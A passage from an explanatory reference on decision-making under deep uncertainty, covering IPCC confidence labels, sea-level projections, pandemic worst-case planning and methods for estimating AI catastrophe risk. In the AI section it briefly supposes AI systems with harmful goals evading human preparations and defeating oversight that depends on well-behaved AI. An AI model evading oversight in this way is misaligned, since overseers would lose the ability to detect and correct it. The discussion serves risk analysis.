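| Above 6°C | 0–0.1 (IPCC finding) | 0–0.2 (illustration) |
| Below 1°C | 0–0.01 (illustration) | 0–0.05 (IPCC finding) |

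The last range is misprinted as 0–0.5 in one place in the preprint. The 0.2 is the area above 6°C under the outer curve with the fattest tail, and the IPCC did not publish this figure.

The IPCC's published findings support a weaker limit. If climate sensitivity has at least a 66% probability of being between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, the probability of all other values, including those above 6°C, is at most about a third. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill (2018), in *Combining Probability with Qualitative Degree-of-Certainty Metrics in Assessment*, conclude that the 2013 findings imply a probability range of 0–0.33 at high confidence.

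The difference could change a decision. Suppose a protective measure costs 15 and prevents a loss of 100 that would occur only if sensitivity exceeded 6°C. A government content with medium confidence uses a probability of 0.1, expects to lose at most 10 without the measure, and does not buy it, while a government that demands high confidence does, whether the upper limit on the probability is 0.2 or 0.33. If the measure cost 25, the second government's choice would depend on which limit was right, and it could not determine that from the published findings.

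The IPCC replaced these values in 2021. Its best estimate is now 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a very likely range of 2–5°C, although it has only medium confidence in the 5°C upper end. The very likely range implies a probability of at most 0.1 for values above 5°C, the same limit that the 2013 report placed on values above 6°C.

### Several confidence levels for one quantity

The 2013 findings look inconsistent if each range of temperatures can have only one confidence level. The IPCC had medium confidence about values above 6°C, yet its high-confidence finding about the middle of the range also limits the probability of those values. Helgeson and colleagues remove the conflict by attaching confidence to the probability claim, not to the temperature range. An author team can then have medium confidence that the probability of exceeding 6°C is below 0.1 and high confidence that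 it is below 0.33. A group of findings is consistent if some family of nested sets could produce all of them.

They also resist a proposal to report likelihood alone wherever possible. The IPCC gave the same range for climate sensitivity, 1.5–4.5°C, in 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013, although the research behind it grew considerably. Reporting only the likelihood range would leave out that growth, which a confidence label can show.

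Bradley and colleagues found no case in which the IPCC gave probabilities for the same outcome at two confidence levels. They recommend doing so where the evidence allows and the result would be informative. When IPCC authors report only one level, they must choose between, for example, "likely" with medium confidence and "more likely than not" with high confidence. Their choice may suggest to readers how much confidence their own decisions require, but the IPCC's guidance contains no advice on how to make it.

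Under Hill's method, the confidence a decision requires depends on the stakes and on the decision-maker's cautiousness. These are matters of value, on which climate scientists have no special authority. Bradley and colleagues therefore want policymakers to say at the start of an assessment which confidence levels they would find useful. A national government planning a coastal barrier may need different levels from a town replacing its drains.

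Bradley and colleagues also call for a shared scale for confidence, comparable to the 0–1 scale for probability. Without one, "high" may mean different things to two author teams, or to the official who reads both. This matters when a decision combines findings. If one team has high confidence that low rainfall is likely and another has high confidence that low temperatures are likely, the nested sets give high confidence to both claims together. They admit that some people will find this implausible. High confidence in both claims does not make a cold, dry season likely, because two events that each have a probability of 0.66 may have a probability of only 0.32 of occurring together.

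### Can authors rank the distributions?

In *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a comment in the journal *Climatic Change*, the philosopher Margherita Harris (2025) advises the IPCC against the proposal, arguing that no reading of "likelihood" makes it both coherent and workable.

Likelihood might mean objective chance, like the bias of a coin. Confidence could then be the authors' degree of belief that the true chance lies within a certain set. Harris accepts that this interpretation is coherent, but it does not fit climate sensitivity, because the published distributions reflect gaps in data and physical understanding, not randomness in nature.

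Alternatively, likelihood might mean how strongly the authors believe something given all the evidence. They would then need a family of distributions, each based on all the evidence but starting from different assumptions. Hardly any such distributions exist, even for climate sensitivity, which scientists have studied in probabilistic terms for much longer than most climate variables. Steven Sherwood and colleagues published one of the first ambitious attempts to combine the lines of evidence on climate sensitivity into a single distribution only in 2020. Harris also knows of no principled way to rank the distributions in such a family. They cannot be ranked by the amount of evidence behind them, because they all rest on the same evidence.

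Another option is to sort the distributions in published studies. Harris thinks, based on a footnote in the 2017 paper, that Bradley and his co-authors have this in mind. She objects that each study uses only part of the evidence. If two independent lines of evidence each make a sensitivity below 2°C improbable, together they make it less probable than either does alone. A range that runs from one study's figure to the other's would exclude this lower probability.

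In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply that Harris has misunderstood them twice. They defend trading precision for confidence and attribute opposition to "an overzealous Bayesianism inapt for the IPCC context". (Bayesians represent beliefs with probabilities, and strict Bayesians always use precise ones.) They also deny being committed to any particular procedure for producing confidence judgements. In any case, they say, the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021–2023) used a version of the procedure that Harris criticises.

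Harris is right about sorting published studies of climate sensitivity, and the IPCC reached its narrower 2021 range by combining lines of evidence. But a team can also build nested sets after combining the evidence, by asking how far it would have to widen a probability range before claiming high confidence. The 2017 paper encouraged Harris's reading by describing the author team as sorting distributions into tiers.

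Her demand for criteria is harder to answer. Bradley and his co-authors themselves call for a shared scale, and without one each team has to decide where medium confidence ends and high confidence begins. This is a reason to be modest about what the sets can deliver, but it hardly favours current practice, since the IPCC's existing labels have the same weakness.

### Sea level in the Sixth Assessment Report

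The sea-level chapter of the Sixth Assessment Report best fits the claim in the reply. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) describes how the chapter team worked. The main difficulty was the ice sheets, especially in Antarctica, where scientists disagree about which processes to include. The team therefore produced four probability distributions for sea-level rise by 2100. Two were based on large groups of ice-sheet models, one on a single model in which tall ice cliffs can collapse into the sea, and one on a formal survey of expert judgement.

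They then drew a "probability box" around the distributions. Every distribution in the box gives the true value at least a 66% probability of lying between the lowest 17th percentile and the highest 83rd percentile found among them. They assigned medium confidence to the box from the two groups of models, and low confidence to a wider box that also covered the cliff-collapse model and the expert survey.

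This is the reverse of the order in the nested sets. Confidence in the sea-level labels refers to the evidence for the physical processes behind each box, while confidence in the nested sets refers to the claim that the right probability lies somewhere inside the range. To use the boxes in Hill's method, an official would have to relabel them, giving the wider box the higher confidence level.

The chapter therefore partly supports the reply. It shows that IPCC authors can sort distributions into tiers according to the evidence behind them, which Harris doubted. But this was easier than with climate sensitivity, because each distribution was already a projection of the total rise. They also did not take the idea from Bradley and his co-authors. Kopp and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Jochen Hinkel and others, and say the chapter's team developed it independently.

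The boxes preserve disagreements that an average, such as the RMS average of hurricane models, hides. For 2300, under very high emissions, the cliff-collapse model gives a sea-level rise of 9.5–16.2 metres and the other methods give 1.7–6.3 metres.

The authors had a practical reason to put both boxes in their main tables and figures. The 2013 report gave a likely range for sea level, with a written warning that the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used those numbers without help from an IPCC author. Four treated the likely range as having a 90% probability, though the IPCC authors meant about 66%. Only one cited the warning as its reason for considering a larger contribution from Antarctica.

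Some official advice already links the choice of projection to the user's attitude to risk. A 2019 IPCC special report noted that planners with a high tolerance for risk, such as those whose investments are easy to adapt, often use the likely range, while those deciding on critical infrastructure also consider higher values and lower-confidence methods. California's 2018 guidance recommended the 83rd percentile for decisions with low risk aversion and an extreme scenario with no assigned probability for decisions with extremely high risk aversion. Both approaches resemble a cautiousness function, although more cautious planners in California mostly choose a higher percentile of a single distribution instead of considering a wider set of distributions.

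### Testing policies before predicting the future

Many policy analysts would instead assess the sea wall or the reservoir using robust decision making, a method associated with the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They start with a proposed policy and look for conditions in which it would fail. They simulate the policy in many possible futures, then use an algorithm to find the few factors that best separate success from failure, a step known as scenario discovery. Planners use the results to revise the policy or add alternatives, and test again. If they use probabilities at all, they usually bring them in at the end.

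*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) explains how such methods relate to decision theory. A decision theorist starts with a table that has a row for each available action, a column for each possible state of the world and a consequence in each cell. Expected utility, maxmin and Hill's method are all ways of choosing a row. They give little guidance on how to fill in the table, which is what the applied methods are mainly used for.

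Helgeson illustrates this with a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs by Casey Brown and colleagues, which uses a method closely related to robust decision making. Brown's team began with the existing reservoirs and a target of at least a 95% chance of meeting demand in any year, whereas the usual procedure would begin with a detailed regional forecast, such as UKCP09 offered, and then look for suitable policies. The team calculated which combinations of temperature and rainfall would cause the system to miss the target. This divided all possible climates into two states, which Helgeson labels "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough", so climate scientists would need to give probabilities for only those two.

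Coarse states make the probabilities more credible but the consequences vaguer. "Too Dry" includes climates with reliability just under 95% and others with far lower reliability, so no single value describes the outcome. The dividing line also depends on the existing reservoirs and may be less useful for judging larger ones.

Robust decision making requires a policymaker to set a clear objective and a threshold for failure, and to be willing to keep revising the options. It shows where each policy is vulnerable, but the policymaker then has to weigh the trade-offs, often without a formal rule. The confidence approach recommends an action, based on a list of options, a value for each outcome, a measure of the stakes and a level of cautiousness. A government could use both approaches. In Boston, for example, it could use stress tests to define the states and improve the options, ask scientists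 for the probability of "Too Dry" at several confidence levels, and apply Hill's method to the result.

Decision-makers who have only a likelihood label may still need to stress-test their plans. Lempert and colleagues give the example of a flood that scientists call extremely unlikely, which means a probability of 0–5%. If a river authority would act very differently at 1% and at 5%, the label is not precise enough for it to decide what to do, and it may be better off with a plan that works at both.

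The IPCC has mostly used these methods to organise and assess information for policymakers, since it does not choose policies itself. Its 2001 report discussed robust decision making, and its latest assessment was the first to define deep uncertainty in its glossary. In that assessment, the working group on impacts used both sets of sea-level projections to stress-test coastal plans. It arranged the options into "adaptation pathways", sequences in which planners start with modest measures and move to others when the sea reaches agreed levels. The working group on cutting emissions assessed more than 1,200 scenarios, but selected the illustrative ones by expert judgement rather than with scenario-discovery algorithms.

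The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used robust decision making to look for ways to reduce water shortages in the Colorado River basin. Costa Rica used it to evaluate its commitments under the Paris Agreement.

Lempert and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop these methods or write IPCC reports, want the panel to go further in its current, seventh assessment. They propose new guidance on uncertainty that also covers strategies for managing it. They also want the IPCC to outline its final synthesis report with policymakers first, then plan the scientific volumes around it. This would give officials the early say that Bradley, Helgeson and Hill recommended in 2017.

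## Pandemics, advanced AI and other catastrophic risks with little evidence

IPCC authors have years to assess decades of research. In early 2020, the British government had a few weeks of data on a new virus and based much of its planning on a single scenario.

### One scenario for a pandemic

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the committee of scientists that advised the UK government on COVID-19, mostly worked with scenarios rather than giving probabilities. The government planned around one of them, the "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst outcome that planners consider likely enough to prepare for. In the National Risk Register, the government's public list of threats, that means at least a 1 in 20,000 chance.

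Bradley and Roussos, in *Following the Science* (2021), accept that a worst-case scenario can help organisations plan within a policy the government has already set. A hospital manager deciding how many beds to clear may sensibly prepare for the worst case, because running out of beds is much worse than having some empty. But Bradley and Roussos argue that the scenario gives the government no coherent basis for choosing the policy itself. The severity of an epidemic depends on R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects, and R depends on what the government does. The worst case therefore depends partly on the policy, so ministers cannot treat it as fixed and pick the best response to it.

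SAGE's modellers dealt with this by agreeing values of R with the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government policy. The scenario was then the worst case only if R stayed at those values. Bradley and Roussos suggest this may explain why the real epidemic was often worse than the scenario.

Ministers could avoid the circularity by asking for a separate worst case under each policy and comparing them, as maxmin does, but they would still lose information. The worst case has R at 3 whether the plausible scenarios put R between 1 and 3 or between 2 and 3, yet only the first range includes a serious possibility that the epidemic will hardly grow. SAGE's scenarios also covered only infections, hospital admissions and deaths, so they might not have been the worst cases once lost income and poor mental health were counted.

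Bradley and Roussos want scientists to report the range of results across all plausible scenarios, with a confidence level for each range. Scientists might give a best estimate of 1.1 for R with low confidence, and say with medium or high confidence that it lies between 1 and 1.2. Ministers could then judge how cautious to be. Bradley and Roussos also want SAGE to commission models that combine health, economic and social effects, and elected authorities to say openly how they weigh deaths against incomes. They do not work out which policy this approach would have favoured in March 2020. They take the IPCC as their precedent for confidence levels, so Harris's question about how to assign them applies here too, and SAGE had far less time than the IPCC to answer it.

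Birch (2021), in *Science and policy in extremis*, attributes SAGE's main early mistake to relying on one set of assumptions. Some were bleak, with 80% of the population infected, 1% of them dying, and about 520,000 excess deaths within three months. But SAGE also assumed that R would start at 2.4, below the already published estimates of 2.7 and 4.7–6.6. It planned as though no vaccine, treatment or effective contact tracing would arrive in time. On that assumption, suppressing the virus in spring would only delay a disastrous wave until autumn, and between 5 and 16 March SAGE advised against full suppression. If a vaccine does arrive, suppression is likely to be far better, so a policy chosen for the worst case can be wrong for a milder one.

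Birch wants planners to consider many scenarios, but he doubts that any policy could do well in all of them. Suppressing the virus would turn out well if a vaccine arrived, but if a more dangerous variant emerged, planners might regret not having built up immunity earlier. He asks advisers to tell ministers which of these "game-changers" they have left out.

### Putting a number on an AI catastrophe

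Epidemiologists could check their models against new cases within weeks, but there are no past catastrophes caused by advanced AI to test an ensemble of models against. The project's list of outputs contains no paper on AI, so the proposals below come from other researchers. The comparisons with the confidence approach are inferences from their work.

Many people in the field express the risk as "P(doom)", their personal probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says there is no standard method for calculating it. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at over 10%. He gave numbers mostly because he thought they communicated his views better than phrases like "significant risk" and made disagreement more productive. If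 he assigns a probability to each premise of his argument, a critic can say which one is too high.

A second reason for using rough numbers is that someone has to decide. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials when they warned of disaster. Where doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. This does not show that each estimate has to be a single number, which Broome would prefer.

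The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction caused by AI is too unlike any past event for anyone to estimate its probability from experience, and that there is no theory from which to derive one.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raise a problem that is most serious for very small estimates. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

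P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Ord and colleagues tested this argument on the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A 10% estimate of the risk from AI is much less exposed to this error, because a small chance of a flaw cannot raise it a thousandfold.

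### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes adding two measures, belief and plausibility, to the single probability. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your belief that it will land on a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could also have stars. The gap between belief and plausibility measures your ignorance. If you assume that the hidden sides are like those you have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3.

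For an AI catastrophe, an expert would give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and probability is C / (C + N). In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Lohn shows that both figures are compatible with the same belief:

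| Group | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

In this version, the groups agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it. The values are hypothetical, because nobody asked the two groups for theirs. Lohn thinks it more likely that their beliefs did differ, because the concerned group pointed to cases of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

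The next step is to combine the experts' judgments, and the results depend heavily on the method. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign their remaining weight to ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, and plausibility is 1. If they instead assign it to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and they contradict each other with weight 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and rescales, which gives a belief and a plausibility of 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, so belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.32. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Lohn suggests a different formula for experts who don't, such as those who have read the same papers.

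Lohn acknowledges that this variety is an important shortcoming and that the experts are still trying to "quantify the unknowable". They have had more practice at estimating probabilities than at estimating belief. He therefore recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. Like the confidence approach, this keeps the weight of evidence separate from the estimate. But it includes no rule for choosing an action. An official also cannot simply use belief and plausibility as the range in maxmin, because they are not always limits on a probability.

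### What belongs on the list?

All these figures are for a catastrophe that someone has already defined, but someone also has to list the ways it could happen or fail to happen. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity might survive: technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people detect and disable the dangerous systems. Disaster requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of disaster is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%.

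Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, doubts that even someone with no information should put the last probability, that oversight fails, at 50%. People may need well-behaved AI to supervise other AI, and methods of oversight that depend on it are unavailable once the systems' goals have turned out badly. If half of the possible methods do, the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%. The probability of disaster then rises from 6.25% to 0.5³ × 0.75 = 9.375%, which is a 50% increase, not roughly 33% as Grossi states.

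He then considers a catch-all for survival stories that nobody has thought of. Giving it a 50% chance of failing halves the original 6.25% probability of disaster to 3.125%. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the probability falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or a range, and so probably none for the probability of disaster. He calls this problem state-space uncertainty, a term from a 2014 paper by Richard Bradley, the project's leader, and Martin Drechsler, so the project leader's work is now used in the literature on AI. Grossi offers no rule for acting under this uncertainty, and his percentages rely on spreading probability evenly when information is lacking, a principle he admits is controversial.

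*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined, and proposes a routine for moving events from the third group to the second. An agency writes a detailed scenario. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimate its probability and the losses it would cause, and also update their estimates for real events. The agency combines the figures into an overall estimate, publishes it with the scenario, and then repeats the process with a new scenario.

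Their model is an exercise that the US government runs for terrorism insurance. The government gave insurers the date, street corner and affected area of an imaginary attack in central Atlanta, and asked them to estimate their losses on property, interrupted business and injured workers.

In the mathematical version, each type of event adds λξ to the expected loss, where λ is its frequency and ξ is its average loss. An analyst who does not write scenarios notices a given type of event only with probability π, and so underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π)λξ on average. For an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $10 billion, λξ is $10 million a year. If π is 0.2, the average shortfall is $8 million a year. But Carpenter and colleagues measure this shortfall against the underwriters' estimates, so the formula does not show that those estimates are accurate.

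Keeping the writers and the underwriters separate is meant to restrain exaggeration, since an underwriter can read a horrifying story and give it a probability near zero. To model this, Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters' errors about frequency get smaller as the imagined disaster gets larger. It is hard to see why this would hold for AI, where the largest disasters have the least evidence. The Atlanta exercise does not help here, because it asked insurers mainly for losses.

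They also acknowledge that writers may keep producing scenarios that resemble familiar ones, that malicious people could learn from what the agency publishes, and that an AI system with harmful goals could avoid the actions humans have prepared for. They therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private. Some events will remain unimagined however long the routine runs, and the estimate excludes these.

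### A safeguard with a side effect

The following example is this reference's own. A safeguard costs 1 and halves the chance p of a loss of 100. The expected results are

without the safeguard: −100p

with the safeguard: −1 − 50p

The safeguard is worth buying if p is above 0.02, which is higher than the sceptics' 0.001 and lower than the concerned group's 0.25.

At p = 0.01, you expect to lose 1.5 with the safeguard and 1 without it, so you don't buy it. If you need more confidence and use a range of 0.002 to 0.05, maxmin uses only the upper end, where you expect to lose 3.5 with the safeguard and 5 without it, so you buy it. If the evidence supports no narrower range than [0, 1], the worst-case losses are 51 and 100, so you buy it again. So far, being more cautious has led you to buy the safeguard.

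Now suppose the safeguard can cause a separate loss of 100, with chance q. The expected result of buying it becomes −1 − 50p − 100q. If nothing is known about q either, its range is also [0, 1], and the worst case with the safeguard is −151. The worst case without it is still −100, so not buying is better under maxmin.

| What you allow for | Worst case with safeguard | Worst case without | Maxmin advice |
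|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | −1.5 | −1 | Don't buy |
| p from 0.002 to 0.05 | −3.5 | −5 | Buy |
| p from 0 to 1 | −51 | −100 | Buy |
| p and q from 0 to 1 | −151 | −100 | Don't buy |

The advice can reverse at much lower values of q. If p is at most 0.05, buying is better only if you can also rule out any q above 0.015.

Grossi describes how such a side effect could arise with AI. A frightening accident leads governments to attempt a ban, and research loses its funding. Someone builds a powerful system anyway, but research on controlling AI has also stalled, so the available methods are out of date. The attempted ban has then made a disaster more likely. Lohn expects that high plausibility figures may lead policymakers to act more aggressively, but in a case like this, aggressive action may also have a high plausibility of causing harm.

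### Possibilities that nobody has listed

Before anyone thought of the side effect, the calculation did not include q. You could have widened the range for p to [0, 1], been completely confident that it contained the right value, and still bought the safeguard. However wide the range for p is, it covers only the chance of the known loss. This is the problem of unawareness, in which people give a relevant possibility no probability because they have not thought of it.

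Maxmin's advice can change each time another possibility is added. If going without the safeguard could also cause a further loss of 100, with a chance anywhere from 0 to 1, the worst case without it becomes −200, and maxmin again advises buying. With ranges this wide, the choice depends on which losses someone happened to list. To include a catch-all for "something else", you have to say how good or bad the unknown outcome would be under each option, as well as how likely it is. If it could be arbitrarily bad under both, neither option has a worst case for maxmin to compare.

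In a 2021 talk, Roussos applied the problem to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are especially important morally. He argued that we are probably unaware of the most significant long-run effects of our actions. A charity that wants to help a particular population over the next few years is in a better position, because most of what it doesn't foresee has little bearing on its aim. In later work with Karim Jebari, Roussos looked at the side effects of attempts to prevent human extinction. Many of the targeted risks have tiny probabilities, so even a small risk from a side effect can be larger than the risk the attempt would remove.

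Anthony DiGiovanni drew on Roussos's talk in a series of essays in 2025. He argues that whether a strategy does more good than harm for everyone, everywhere and for all time is unusually sensitive to factors we haven't thought of, and that our intuitions can't account for those factors precisely enough to be trusted. In the third essay, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, he concludes that our estimates of two strategies should be "so severely imprecise that they're incomparable", unless someone can give further reasons to limit the possible difference between them. People who care only about the impartial good would then have no reason to prefer either strategy.

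This differs from maxmin, which still selects an option on the widest range. It is closer to Hill's version of the confidence approach in which preferences can be indeterminate. If an option must be at least as good as the other at every value of p, neither buying the safeguard nor going without it qualifies on [0, 1], even without the side effect, because buying is better when p is above 0.02 and worse when p is below it.

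Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, had taken the opposite view. They treat unawareness much like ordinary uncertainty, arguing that all models leave out detail and that an action can still be reasonable given what people know when they choose it. They admit that a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have overlooked the benefits of science and supported spreading Christianity by force. They also suggest giving the catch-all a probability and a value. Critics reply that Greaves and MacAskill do not explain where the value would come from, and Grossi's calculation shows how much can depend on such a guess.

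*A case for ignoring unawareness*, a reply to DiGiovanni, argues on pragmatic grounds that we lose nothing by assuming he is wrong, because if he is right, we have no good reason to choose any action over another. DiGiovanni had anticipated this argument and responded that people can have reasons to act besides the impartial good, such as avoiding dishonesty or showing compassion, and that these should decide if impartial reasons give no guidance. The pragmatic argument therefore works only for someone who recognises no reasons except the impartial good.

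DiGiovanni's readers have also objected that two things can be comparable even if any guess about how they compare is arbitrary. If two objects differ in mass by a millionth of a kilogram and you cannot measure the difference, your guess about which is heavier is arbitrary, but one may still be heavier. DiGiovanni could accept this about the objects, since his argument concerns what our evidence entitles us to believe. You can also treat the objects' expected masses as practically equal because you know that any difference is tiny, but people comparing strategies for the far future do not know that the strategies differ so little.

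The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin make a more constructive proposal, which is to look at how the unforeseen consequences of similar past decisions turned out. Katie Steele, a co-investigator on the LSE project, and Orri Stefánsson have defended it as a way to narrow the value of the catch-all. It could help a health ministry that has introduced many vaccines and recorded their unexpected effects. But someone planning for the far future, or for AI systems much more powerful than any yet built, has few comparable decisions to learn from.
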